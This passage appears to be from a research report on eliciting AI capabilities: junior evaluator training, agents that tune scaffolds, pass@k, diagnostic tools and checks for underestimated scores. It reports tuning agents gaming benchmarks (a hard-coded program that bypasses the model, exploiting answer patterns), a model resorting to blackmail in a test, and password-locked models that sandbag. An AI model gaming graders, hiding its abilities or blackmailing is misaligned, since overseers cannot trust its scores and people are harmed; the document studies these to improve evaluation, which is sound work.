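Practice alone may not be enough to teach the skills in the last column. When a fix works, the feedback is clear, but a failed fix may mean that the diagnosis was wrong, the fix was badly made, or the model can't do the task. An evaluator who gives up after a failed fix may never learn that a better one existed. Juniors could get better feedback from old cases in which an expert later raised the score. For instance, a trainer might give them failed transcripts from the first version of Naptime and see whether they notice what the prompt left out.

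### How junior evaluators learn

Juniors may be able to learn some of this judgement quickly. Clearer written definitions and practice on examples seem to have helped Li and colleagues' annotators agree on the causes of agent failures.

METR expected that developers could train GPT-4 to recognise with high accuracy the spurious failures caused by a model's habits, but as of 2024 it had not tested this. If METR is right, labelled examples can pass on judgement that nobody has turned into rules, and people could presumably learn from the same examples.

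Public accounts of how evaluators learn their work are rare. One of the most detailed is *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025). Abbas, Waggoner and Olive run the collection of ready-made evaluations for Inspect. Volunteers help build the collection in five-week groups, and one technical project manager supervises five to ten engineers. After an introductory week, each volunteer writes a plan for turning a published benchmark into working software, which the manager and another volunteer review. The volunteers then write the code and, in pairs, check each other's versions on part of the data.

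As part of the process, people read the transcripts of every new evaluation to confirm that a leading model or a human can complete the tasks, which helps them find broken tools. If an agent fails every task, the volunteer has to rule out "obvious fixable issues" as the cause. This safeguard is sensible, but it relies on the same word that causes trouble in METR's rules. It would also miss an agent that solves 30% of the tasks when it could solve 60%.

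The programme also teaches volunteers to reproduce a published score rather than to find the highest one. They run leading models on a sample of the tasks, often capped at $100 or at 10–20% of the data, and investigate if the result differs from the published one by more than 5%. If a volunteer had rebuilt InterCode-CTF with its original agent and measured about 40% for GPT-4, the evaluation would have passed. Abbas and colleagues deliberately leave out elicitation to keep results consistent between models, though they acknowledge that this can favour some models and hide what others can do. A volunteer could therefore finish the programme able to build evaluations competently but with little practice in elicitation.

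The Glasgow physicists trained very differently. During the June 1999 visit, a small group spent about 90 hours in the laboratory with one expert, working on the measurement they wanted to learn. A member of the group then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. An evaluation team could copy this by having a junior and an expert elicit the same new model together for a week, but the expert would have less time for other work. Teams adopt standard software partly to save experts' time.

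### From missing judgement to a low score

Even if juniors lack some judgement that nobody can write down, the scores they report may be only slightly too low. Suppose an expert could raise a model's score from 40% to 60%. Better settings, which good software could supply, might account for 12 of those 20 points, and a fix from a published list might account for another 5. A junior with the software and the list would then report 57%. On an unfamiliar model, the software and list might recover only 5 points, and the junior would report 45%. Nobody has measured how much of real elicitation gaps software and published fixes can close, so we can't tell from this example how large the underestimate usually is.

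The argument may also put too much weight on seniority. The Glasgow physicists were not beginners, but they still needed contact with someone who had already made that measurement work. When a model is a week old, there may be no such person outside the company that built it, so an experienced evaluator may have to learn how it behaves alongside the junior.

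## Can AI agents do the tuning in place of experts?

If nobody outside the developer knows a new model well, a program that tries many setups might find a good one sooner than a person would. Researchers built several such programs in 2026. In each, an AI agent edits the scaffold around a model without changing the model itself, tests the new version and uses the results to plan the next edit.

### How Meta-Harness tunes a scaffold

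Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, gave the tuning to Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. The process has five steps:

1. People supply one or more starting scaffolds and a set of tasks for tuning. The software runs each scaffold on the tasks and saves its code, scores and transcripts in a folder.
2. The tuning agent looks through the folders with ordinary search commands, works out why runs failed and writes new scaffolds.
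3. The software checks that each new scaffold runs, tests it on the tuning tasks and saves the results in another folder.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, typically for 20 rounds and about 60 scaffolds. This takes a few hours.
5. The software runs the best scaffolds on test tasks that the agent has never seen.

The agent has to search the folders because they contain more than it could read. One test of a scaffold can produce 10 million tokens of records. In the most demanding experiment, the agent opened a median of 82 files per round.

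Transcripts seem to matter as much to this agent as to a human elicitor. On a set of text classification tasks, the median scaffold reached 50.0% accuracy when the agent could read transcripts, but 34.6% when it saw only code and scores. AI-written summaries of the transcripts hardly helped (34.9%).

Lee and colleagues also had the agent tune a scaffold for Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 difficult command-line tasks, and it worked much as a careful human elicitor would have. Early in the search, it wrote two scaffolds that each combined a structural fix with a new prompt, and both did worse than before. It identified the shared prompt as the likely cause and tried the structural fixes without it. Later it made a safer change that only added to the existing scaffold, which produced the best version of the search.

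| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.0% | 27.5% |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 28.3% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% | 33.7% |
| Goose | not listed | 35.5% |
| ForgeCode | 81.8% | not listed |
| Meta-Harness | 76.4% | 37.6% |

Among agents using Opus 4.6, the Meta-Harness scaffold ranked second to ForgeCode, whose score Lee and colleagues could not reproduce from its public code. It ranked first among agents using Haiku 4.5. People built all the competing scaffolds. However, the search started from Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA, so its result builds on a lot of expert work. With Opus 4.6, it beat Terminus-KIRA by 1.7 points, or about one and a half tasks.

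On this benchmark, the agent tuned the scaffold on the same 89 tasks used to measure it. Lee and colleagues argue that the benchmark is too small to split and that people who design competing scaffolds tune on it too. That makes the ranking reasonably fair, but 76.4% probably overestimates the scaffold's score on new tasks of the same kind. Their other experiments used separate tasks for tuning and testing. On nine classification datasets not used in the search, the tuned scaffold averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the best method designed by people.

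### HarnessFlow

In *HarnessFlow*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept tuning and test tasks separate on all six of their benchmarks, which cover programming, customer service, web research and similar work. Their software chooses which earlier scaffold the agent improves next. It picks from the five best so far, usually favouring high scores but sometimes versions that the agent has rarely built on. This makes the agent less likely to use all its attempts on one idea. The agent gets 15 attempts per benchmark, and the software runs each new scaffold five times on every tuning task.

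GPT-5.4 mini averaged 58.59% on the test tasks with the plain agents that come with the benchmarks, and 69.48% after tuning, a gain of 10.89 points. The largest gain was 21.7 points on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and the smallest was 4.2 points on a set of hard programming problems. Meta-Harness averaged 65.53% with the same number of tries.

Much of that gain was available without any search. Unmodified Codex averaged 64.82%, so switching from the plain agents to Codex would have gained about 6.2 of the 10.9 points. The other 4.7 are a better guide to what tuning adds to a good default. Hong and colleagues also gave the agent a library of ready-made components, including some for memory and checking tool calls, so it didn't have to invent everything itself.

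### One attempt or many

These scores show how often a model succeeds on a single attempt. An evaluator who wants the upper limit of a model's ability may care more about pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. To estimate it for a task, the evaluator runs the task *n* times, counts the successes *c*, and calculates

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs that all failed. The fraction is therefore the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain no success. The benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks.

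Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 10 runs. Its pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 0.20. Of the 252 ways to choose five of those runs, 56 include only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78. A simpler method treats 0.20 as the true success rate and gives 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, but with few runs it underestimates pass@5 on average.

One scaffold can have a higher pass@1 than another but a lower pass@k. If a model using the first scaffold always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, it scores 50% however many attempts it gets. If the second scaffold gives the same model a 10% chance of solving each task on each attempt, the model scores 10% with one attempt but more than 99% with 64.

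Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, looked for this pattern in scaffolds tuned with Meta-Harness. They use "elicitation" in a narrow sense, for more frequent success on tasks that the model could already solve sometimes. They call it "expansion" when the model solves tasks it had never solved. (To a safety evaluator, both would usually count as elicitation.)

One test compared GPT-OSS-20B in a tuned scaffold with the larger GPT-OSS-120B in a plain one on LawBench, where the model predicts the criminal charges in 100 legal cases. With one attempt, the smaller model led by 16.05 points. The lead disappeared at 11 attempts, and with 64 attempts the smaller model had solved 56% of the cases and the larger one 60%.

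An evaluator can't replace the model under test with a larger one, so the change in the smaller model's results is more relevant. Tuning raised its score by about 25 points with one attempt per case but by only 3 points with 64 attempts, from 53 cases to 56. With 64 attempts, it solved 7 new cases and failed 4 that it had solved with the plain scaffold. Most of the single-attempt gain was therefore elicitation in the narrow sense. The two scaffolds together solved 60 cases, though with twice as many attempts, so an evaluator looking for the upper limit shouldn't discard the plain scaffold's results.

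Tuning can help more when the model has to gather information. One question in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The plain scaffold reused the original question for its second search and never found the article on the producer, George Litto, in 128 runs. The tuned scaffold searched for the connecting item it had just identified, found the article in 125 runs and answered correctly in 122. Even many more attempts with the plain scaffold seemed unlikely to help.

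Hard questions benefited less. One search produced 40 scaffolds for Qwen3-8B, and on the hard HotpotQA questions all of them scored below the larger Qwen3-32B at every number of attempts. When Kim and colleagues repeated the search with more hard questions in the tuning set, success on one attempt rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, but the share solved within 128 attempts stayed at 73.2%.

These results suggest telling the tuning agent to maximise pass@k for some realistic *k*. If it maximises pass@1 instead, it may discard the best scaffold for repeated attempts. In one of Kim and colleagues' searches, the scaffold with the highest pass@1 was not the one with the highest pass@128. The right *k* depends on whether the user could recognise a success. A hacker can see that an exploit worked, but someone who gets 64 different answers to a legal question may not know which one is right. With a large *k*,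 lucky guesses also count as successes.

An evaluator should try simpler changes before running a search. On the hard tasks in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, GPT-OSS-120B solved 82.5% within 128 attempts at medium reasoning effort. Two tuned scaffolds raised this to 88.9% and 92.1%. The plain scaffold also reached 92.1% at high effort, which requires changing only one setting.

### How much depends on the model doing the tuning

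A junior who hands the work to an AI agent still has to choose the agent. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) compared five models as tuners on four sets of tasks. Each model tuned each scaffold three times in each of three coding tools, for 180 searches in all. The tuners could read the results of development tasks, saw only an overall score for a second group of tasks, and never saw the test tasks.

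Ursekar and colleagues report the share of the possible improvement that each tuner achieved:

gain = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

On OfficeQA, a set of questions about business documents, the starting scaffold scored 34%. Claude Opus 5's gain was 0.67 in its best coding tool, so its scaffolds averaged 34 + 0.67 × 66 ≈ 78%. GPT-5.6 Terra's gain was 0.21 in its worst tool, so its scaffolds averaged about 48%. The table shows the other gains converted the same way.

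| Tasks | Starting scaffold | Weakest tuner and tool | Strongest tuner and tool | Best ready-made agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 34% | 48% | 78% | 73% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 46% | 51% | 76% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench | 24% | 27% | 45% | 61% |
| GAIA | 0% | 15% | 45% | 51% |

The models clearly differed in tuning skill in seven of the ten pairwise comparisons, with Claude Opus 5 the best and GPT-5.6 Terra the worst. Newer releases were generally better at tuning than older ones from the same developer, so models released since the study may well do better.

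The last column shows that a poor scaffold can still score below a ready-made agent after tuning. On Terminal-Bench and GAIA, even the best tuner on average fell short of an unmodified ready-made agent. The Terminal-Bench comparison is uncertain, because Ursekar and colleagues report 61% for the ready-made agent OpenCode in one place and 38% in another. On the other two benchmarks, the best tuner beat the best ready-made agent by 5 or 6 points, but the weakest tuner trailed that agent by about 25 points on OfficeQA and 19 on BrowseComp-Plus.

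AI tuners gain much less when they start from a good scaffold. On GAIA, the average improvement across all tuners was 31 points from a scaffold that didn't work at all, about 9 points from OpenCode and about 1 point from a better research agent. On Terminal-Bench, the average improvement from OpenCode was also about 1 point. Ready-made scaffolds may already include most of the improvements these tuners know how to make, or the tuners may miss improvements that an expert could still find. The study had no human tuners, so it can't show whether an expert would have gained more.

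The tuners rarely read failures closely, requesting full transcripts in only 7 of the 180 searches. Those that spent more of their time on evaluation output tended to gain less. This does not necessarily contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that transcripts help, because Lee and colleagues deliberately gave and withheld transcripts, whereas Ursekar and colleagues observed what tuners chose to do. Tuners that were struggling may have read more. Short reports on each task may also have been enough to locate the simpler faults.

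Some of the improvement came from extra computation. In one search on OfficeQA, Claude Opus 5 first made the scaffold run three parallel attempts at each question and combine the answers. Several of its later changes mostly raised the number of attempts, eventually to six. An evaluator could have achieved that part of the gain without a tuning agent.

### Gains that disappear on new tasks

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether tuning helps on new tasks from the same benchmark. They split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for tuning, 10 for choosing among scaffolds and 34 for the final test. The starting scaffold had only a command line. Across three models, the average test score was 63.2% both before and after tuning. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

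With only 34 test tasks, a real gain of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed. Hong and colleagues found much larger gains, but they had about 100 tuning tasks per benchmark, ran each task five times and gave the agent more scaffolds to try. There may also be little room for improvement on Terminal-Bench, since Wang and colleagues think a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that models can solve.

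Wang and colleagues also compared tuning with repeated attempts. On all 89 tasks, when the benchmark's own tests could be used to identify a correct answer, five independent attempts in the unmodified scaffold solved 82.0% of tasks on average, while five rounds of tuning solved 79.0%. When the model could see the test results and revise its work, it solved 87.1%. Without tests to guide it, the tuning agent lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%.

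Letting a model rewrite its own scaffold helped greatly in unfamiliar games. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to discover the rules and goal of each game by playing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could only revise its play, and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its scaffold (its memory, instructions and tools) as it played, with the same limit of 2,000 actions. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. In one game, tools that the model wrote for itself raised its score from 11.8 to a perfect 100. The scaffold only has to work for the game being played. A safety evaluator who wants to know whether a model can break into one particular network is in a similar position, provided the network gives the agent equally detailed feedback.

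### Shortcuts that raise the score

Tuning can also make a score too high. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divided the gains from three tuning methods into parts. They gave the starting scaffold as much computation as the tuned one used, to see how much of the gain extra computation could explain. They also removed any shortcuts they found in the tuned scaffold and measured how far its score fell. The genuine improvement was at most the gain that remained, since they may have missed some shortcuts.

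Tuning raised a small Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 27.1 points. Shortcuts and extra computation each accounted for 23% of the gain (about 6 points), leaving up to 15 points of real improvement. Across the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%.

The 54% depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. In LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test, 21 of the 35 tuning questions included an option stating that another answer was correct but a stronger result could be proved, and that option was always right. All three tuning methods found this pattern. Two added an instruction to choose that option, and the third added code that recognised it by its wording. On SWE-bench Verified, shortcuts explained none of the gain in four of the five significant cases.

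The most extreme shortcut appeared in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The tuning agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote a 503-line program that looked up where objects usually are and followed fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them. The program solved every tuning task without calling the model it was supposed to help. An evaluator who saw only the score would have credited a tiny model with the program's work. The same thing could happen less obviously in a hacking test if a strong tuner wrote an exploit into the scaffold for a weak model.

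A separate test set doesn't reliably catch shortcuts in a scaffold. The ALFWorld programs also did nearly perfectly on types of test tasks the tuner had not seen, perhaps because Opus 4.8 already had knowledge of the game. In LiveMath, the test set had the same flaw as the tuning set. One small model correctly answered all 53 test questions with the special option, but only 22 of the other 71. Someone has to read the scaffold's code, which is easier than finding a shortcut inside a model. Ding and colleagues had an AI agent look for shortcuts and a person review its proposals.

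Even a legitimate improvement can fail when someone reuses the scaffold for another kind of task. Kim and colleagues found that one of their scaffolds chose its prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. For tests with many short labels, it chose a prompt that allowed several answers, which suited LawBench. But on a set of bank customers' questions with one right answer each, it sometimes gave two, and with 64 attempts it scored 11 points lower than the plain scaffold.

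### Grading, cost and the choice of objective

A tuning agent learns from scores, so it needs tasks that software can grade accurately. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited failed runs from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the failures were wrong verdicts. Usually the scoring program had rejected an acceptable answer, and in other cases the task itself was broken. An agent that trusts such scores may discard a good scaffold or learn to satisfy a faulty grader. The problem is worse for abilities that no program can grade, such as giving useful advice on a laboratory experiment, where each round of tuning would need experts or an AI judge.

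The scores also have to vary between versions of the scaffold. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), a DeepSeek model rewrote its own scaffold for a series of text games. It gained between 15 and 39 points on games of moderate difficulty but nothing on NetHack, the hardest. Zhou attributes the NetHack result to weak feedback and to the limits of the model. An evaluator needs to separate these two causes, because if every version scores about zero, the tuner can't tell a promising change from a useless one, and a failed search is then poor evidence that the model lacks the ability. An expert could add partial credit for intermediate steps, which would let the tuner detect smaller improvements.

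A search can be expensive. With 100 tuning tasks, 15 new scaffolds and five runs of each task, as in HarnessFlow, the evaluator pays for 7,500 runs. At the $10 that AISI has paid for a long hacking run, that would cost $75,000. With 20 tasks and one run of each, the search would cost only $3,000, but the choice of scaffold would then depend largely on luck. If the model has a 50% chance of solving each task, the standard error of each score is √(0.25/20) ≈ 11 points, and the highest score among 15 equally good scaffolds would be about 19 points too high on average. In the larger search, it would be about 4 points too high.

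Ursekar and colleagues saw signs of this in practice. In 115 of 162 searches, the chosen scaffold's score on the test tasks was lower than the best score from the search. A fresh test set corrects the reported score, but it can't recover a better scaffold that the tuner rejected because it scored poorly by chance.

Someone also has to decide what counts as an improvement. In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used more than 3,000 runs in about 500 environments to look for ways to save tokens. They fixed the measures and the acceptable loss of performance in advance, and kept them out of the tuning agent's control so that it could not game them. The resulting scaffold combined four changes. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it used 49% fewer tokens than the original scaffold and kept 93.7% of its score. That trade-off is good for a software company, but a safety evaluator who adopted the scaffold would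 have made the model look weaker. Using only one of the four changes raised the score by about 5%, though Liu and colleagues picked that change after seeing how each one scored on the same benchmark.

### AI tools that diagnose evaluations

Other tools look for faults in the evaluation rather than changing the scaffold. They could do some of the work an elicitor does when reading failed runs. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built AI scanners for four faults: access to the right answers, broken tools, tasks that a model can pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. They present the scanners as a proof of concept and say that the lack of common evaluation standards makes the scanners less accurate.

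In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), researchers used such an AI tool to help read the logs, found a major bug in one scaffold for τ-bench, and removed that scaffold's results. On two other benchmarks, the agent's final answer violated an explicit instruction in more than 60% of failed tasks. A better prompt might fix such a simple, frequent fault, although in some cases the scaffold and the benchmark gave conflicting instructions.

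Finding the cause of a failure is harder than finding a wrong verdict. In the audit of computer-use benchmarks, two AI judges agreed fairly well on whether a verdict was right (kappa 0.71) but only moderately on why a run had failed (0.41). *ProbeAgent* (2026) checks an explanation by building new tasks that keep the suspected cause but change everything else, then running the same agent to see whether the mistake returns. If it does, the explanation is more likely to be right, and an elicitor knows what to fix.

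A diagnostic tool also reflects its designers' definition of a fault. The rules in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) attribute a timeout to the agent if an inefficient strategy caused it. That makes sense for deciding whether a task is fair, but METR's guidelines treat some of these failures as spurious because a short instruction might prevent them. A junior who used the auditing tool for elicitation could therefore leave a fixable failure uncorrected because the tool found no fault in the task.

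Some tools run experiments on the evaluation itself. Thomson built Prism, a group of AI agents that form a hypothesis about a test, change one feature of it and compare the results. In one investigation, the agents removed lines that encouraged GPT-4.1 to act independently in a blackmail scenario. As a control, they also replaced the lines with neutral sentences of similar length. The model still used blackmail, but more often indirectly, for example through an ally, and the test's scoring missed many of these cases. After a person chose the test and the general question, Prism ran the investigation without help. However, it was investigating the model's behaviour, not how to get the highest score out of it.

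### A junior evaluator with a tuning agent

No published study seems to have given junior evaluators a tuning agent and compared their scores with those of experts. Seong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, come closest to promising that this would succeed. They work for a start-up that plans to sell a system requiring "no harness engineering expertise", but their paper describes the system's design and reports no experiments.

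*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* provides some indirect evidence. Its evaluation agent uses written packages of instructions and code about how to evaluate, which its designers call skills. When the user made only a vague request, such as "evaluate this agent", its work matched or beat that of the alternatives in 95% of comparisons. With detailed requests, it did so in 80%. This suggests that such a tool is most useful to people who don't know what to ask for. But the alternatives were other AI systems, and the study judged the quality of the evaluation code and reports, not how much ability they drew out of a model.

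On programming tasks with reliable grading and a good starting scaffold, someone junior with a strong tuning agent could probably do much of an expert's routine work, because the agent can read many more transcripts and try many more changes in a day. The agent may also improve on what experts have built, as one did by a few points in HarnessFlow. Tuning for an unfamiliar test of dangerous abilities would be much harder. None of these studies tuned a scaffold specifically for such a test, and a commercial model might refuse to help improve an attack. A model suspected of hiding its abilities also shouldn't tune its own scaffold.

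The junior would have to choose the tuner, the starting scaffold, the number of attempts that matters and the tasks to hold out for the final test. They would also have to notice when the scaffold, rather than the model, was solving the task. A checklist could cover some of this, such as confirming that the scaffold calls the model. It is harder to write a rule for recognising when a hint in a prompt gives away half the solution.

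The proposed comparison of juniors and experts could test this by adding another 20 juniors who each get a tuning agent. The organisers should also run the agent with standard instructions and no human involvement. If it scores as well alone as with a junior, the juniors' choices did not improve the score. If the experts still score higher, giving them the same agent would show whether their knowledge adds anything to its tuning.

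## How can a team with few experts catch an underestimate?

Few teams have the resources for an experiment like that, and most have to decide for themselves whether to believe a low score. Several checks can help, and they take anywhere from an hour of a junior's time to weeks of expert work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question which steps evaluators with few resources should put first. It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least time and expertise, because if the setup is broken, an expert who reads the failed runs will learn little else.

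### Checks that a junior can run

The table shows four warning signs from the 2024 guidelines by METR. They complement the plateau check on token budgets, which software can do.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model fail easy tasks? | Broken tools, refusals, garbled instructions | Faults that affect only long or hard tasks | A junior |
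| Do repeated runs of one task get very different scores? | Crashes, ambiguous instructions | Faults that lower every run equally | Software, then a junior |
| Does the model do worse than an older one? | A setup that doesn't suit the new model | Faults that hold both models back | A junior |
| Does a well-known model get its expected score? | Faults in the harness, the hosting or the team's procedure | Problems that only the new model has | A junior, if a careful published score exists |

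The first check is whether success rates fall as METR expects, in an S-shaped curve from almost 100% on the easiest tasks to almost zero on the hardest. Suppose a model passes only 70% of the tasks that take a person ten minutes, but 20% of those that take more than a week. Its setup may have made it fail some easy tasks, or it may have passed some hard ones by lucky guesses.

METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max show how comparing a new model with an older one can reveal an underestimate. In OpenAI's Codex tool, METR estimated the new model's time horizon at under an hour. The older GPT-5 had reached 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's scaffold, so an evaluator who had tried only Codex would have had good reason to suspect the setup. (METR's usual scaffold gave the new model 2 hours 42 minutes, though on a slightly different set of tasks.) But if a mediocre setup had produced 2 hours 20 minutes, the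 new model would have looked like a small improvement, and the evaluator would have had little reason to investigate.

Small differences are also hard to interpret. If two models each attempt 100 tasks once and solve about half, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so a new model could score 5 points lower by chance alone. METR recommends the test with a well-known model but had not decided how close its score should be to the expected score.

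Once a team under pressure has seen the results, it can easily explain away a warning. In *PREP-Eval v1.0*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues recommend that evaluators register their plan in a time-stamped repository before collecting the main data, and later explain every departure from it. They designed the protocol partly for newcomers and small teams. A junior evaluator could use it, though it isn't specifically about elicitation, to commit in advance to a rule such as calling in the expert if the model fails more than one in ten of the easiest tasks.

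### Asking the developer

The developer usually knows more about a new model than any outside expert, and asking takes little effort. During the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR sent OpenAI a checklist of questions and based part of its risk assessment on the answers. OpenAI said it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. It also said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.

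METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. The statements could reveal a technique that OpenAI knew about and METR had missed, but not one that both had missed. The word "drastically" also does not rule out many moderate improvements that together make a large one. OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result and the right to review and approve METR's post. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

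Contact with the developer can still prevent serious mistakes. Eight days into the evaluation, METR learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally rerun its tests. An outside team could have read hundreds of transcripts without discovering such a bug. METR collected its main results after this warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days after the warning.

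### One expert, eight juniors and 300 failed runs

Suppose 300 of a team's 500 runs failed, so the score is 40%. METR's guidelines require reading and explaining each failure. If that takes half an hour per failure, eight juniors can finish in about 19 hours each. The expert has 15 hours to spare, enough for 30 runs, and picks them at random.

Suppose also that a small fix would have turned *K* of the 300 failures into successes. The chance that the expert's sample of *n* runs includes none of them is

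C(300 − *K*, *n*) / C(300, *n*),

where C counts the ways to choose runs, as in the formula for pass@k. If 30 of the failures are fixable, a sample of 30 has only about a 4% chance of missing them all. If only three are fixable, the chance is 73%.

The table shows what the team can conclude if the expert finds nothing fixable. The third column gives the largest number of fixable failures still plausible at 95% confidence.

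| Runs the expert reads | Expert's time | Failures that could still be fixable | Possible underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 hours | 76 | 15 points |
| 30 | 15 hours | 27 | 5 points |
| 60 | 30 hours | 13 | 3 points |
| 150 | 75 hours | 4 | 1 point |

With 30 clean runs, the team could report that small fixes would probably not have raised the score above about 45%. That is a useful result for two days of an expert's time, but it assumes that the expert recognises every fixable failure. If the expert recognises only 70% of them, there could be up to about 40 fixable failures, worth 8 points. The calculation also covers only failures with a known kind of fix, so a very different scaffold might still do much better.

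If the expert finds fixable failures, the team should fix the causes and run the test again, because the sample is too small to use for correcting the score. If 3 of 30 sampled failures are fixable, for example, the estimated share is 10%, but the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%.

The juniors' notes can help the expert choose which runs to read. If the juniors sort the failures by apparent cause, the expert might read 20 runs at random and choose ten more from the groups that puzzle the juniors most. This makes the expert more likely to find a cause that many runs share, but it raises the number of fixable failures that could go unnoticed from 27 to 40, because only the random runs support the calculation. Comparing the expert's notes with the juniors' on the same 30 runs also gives a rough idea of how far to trust the juniors on the other 270.

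### Attestation and a second attempt

When evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, METR requires only that they know of no approach that would predictably produce a large gain. They don't have to rule out that another team might find a large gain within a week by trying a hundred strategies. In METR's accompanying protocol, the test is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score.

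The declaration makes someone responsible for the result and discourages a team from ignoring an improvement it already knows about. But its value is limited by what the signers know.

METR therefore proposed checking the declarations afterwards, either by having another team try to beat the score or by comparing the forecast abilities with those the model later shows. METR later did a partial check of the first kind when it compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, although it produced both sets of results itself.

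For a fair check, the organisers should decide in advance what counts as a significant improvement, perhaps 10 points within a week. The second team tunes on the dev set, and then both teams' final setups run on tasks that neither has seen. If the second team clearly scores higher, the first score was too low. If it doesn't, the result is reassuring only if the second team worked differently from the first. Two teams that learned from the same expert and use the same harness may overlook the same things, as the government institutes did in their hacking exercise.

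An organisation with one expert would struggle to staff a second team. Two such organisations could exchange experts for a week, or a team could check only the scores that matter most, such as those just below a danger threshold. Over several years, the results would also show how often each team's declarations had been wrong.

A team can open the second attempt to anyone by offering a bounty for beating its score. In Palisade Research's second hacking competition, an outside team's agent solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's own entry, so outsiders can find improvements that a specialist organisation has missed. The team would publish the dev set, keep the test set private and run the entries itself. Its expert would then need to read only the winning scaffolds, to check that they don't contain the answers.

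Outsiders competing for a bounty need access to the model and to realistic tasks. A company is unlikely to give the public an unreleased model, and tasks about biological weapons are too dangerous to publish. A bounty is therefore most useful after release, or on harmless tasks that need similar skills. An unclaimed prize is weak evidence that the team's estimate was right, because the prize may have been too small to attract good entrants.

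### Fine-tuning and password-locked models

The costliest check is to train the model on the task and see whether its score rises. To find out how well this works, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know, such as the password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game*. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained theirs to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained the password, then tried to recover the ability without it. A simple measure of success is

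share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score).

If a password-locked model scores 20% without the password and 60% with it, and elicitation raises its score to 50% without the password, the evaluator has recovered 30 of the 40 hidden points, or 75%.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one contains little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even those with different passwords. Bad demonstrations were a bigger obstacle. When a weak model wrote the examples, the locked model outperformed the weak model but often remained far below its own full ability, however many examples it saw.

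Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the ability on programming tasks but worked much worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. An evaluation team could have the same problem on a dangerous task that no one on the team can demonstrate and that the model almost never completes.

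*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes another way to recover the ability, which changes the model's internal activity instead of retraining it. This method did as well as fine-tuning on eleven locked models. It recovered 99% and 94% of the difference on two versions of Mistral-7B that other researchers had locked, but only 44% on Gemma-2-9B.

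*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a realistic exercise in which one group prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless given a password. A second group of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find out which ones. They read transcripts, tried many prompts and examined the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

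Both of the easier methods misled the group. It tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, and found that even irrelevant ones could raise a harmless model's score. In the transcripts, another harmless model looked suspicious because it kept repeating failed commands. It was a small model disguised as a larger one, and the group had expected it to be more capable. A junior who reads transcripts with a fixed idea of what a model should be able to do could make the same mistake.

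Training on one correct demonstration of the task itself fully recovered the hidden ability in both models. The group had no time to set this up for tasks with tools, so it missed one of the two models, and Taylor and colleagues confirmed that case only afterwards. Training on other tasks didn't recover the ability in the model with a single hidden ability, and training against refusals didn't work on either model.

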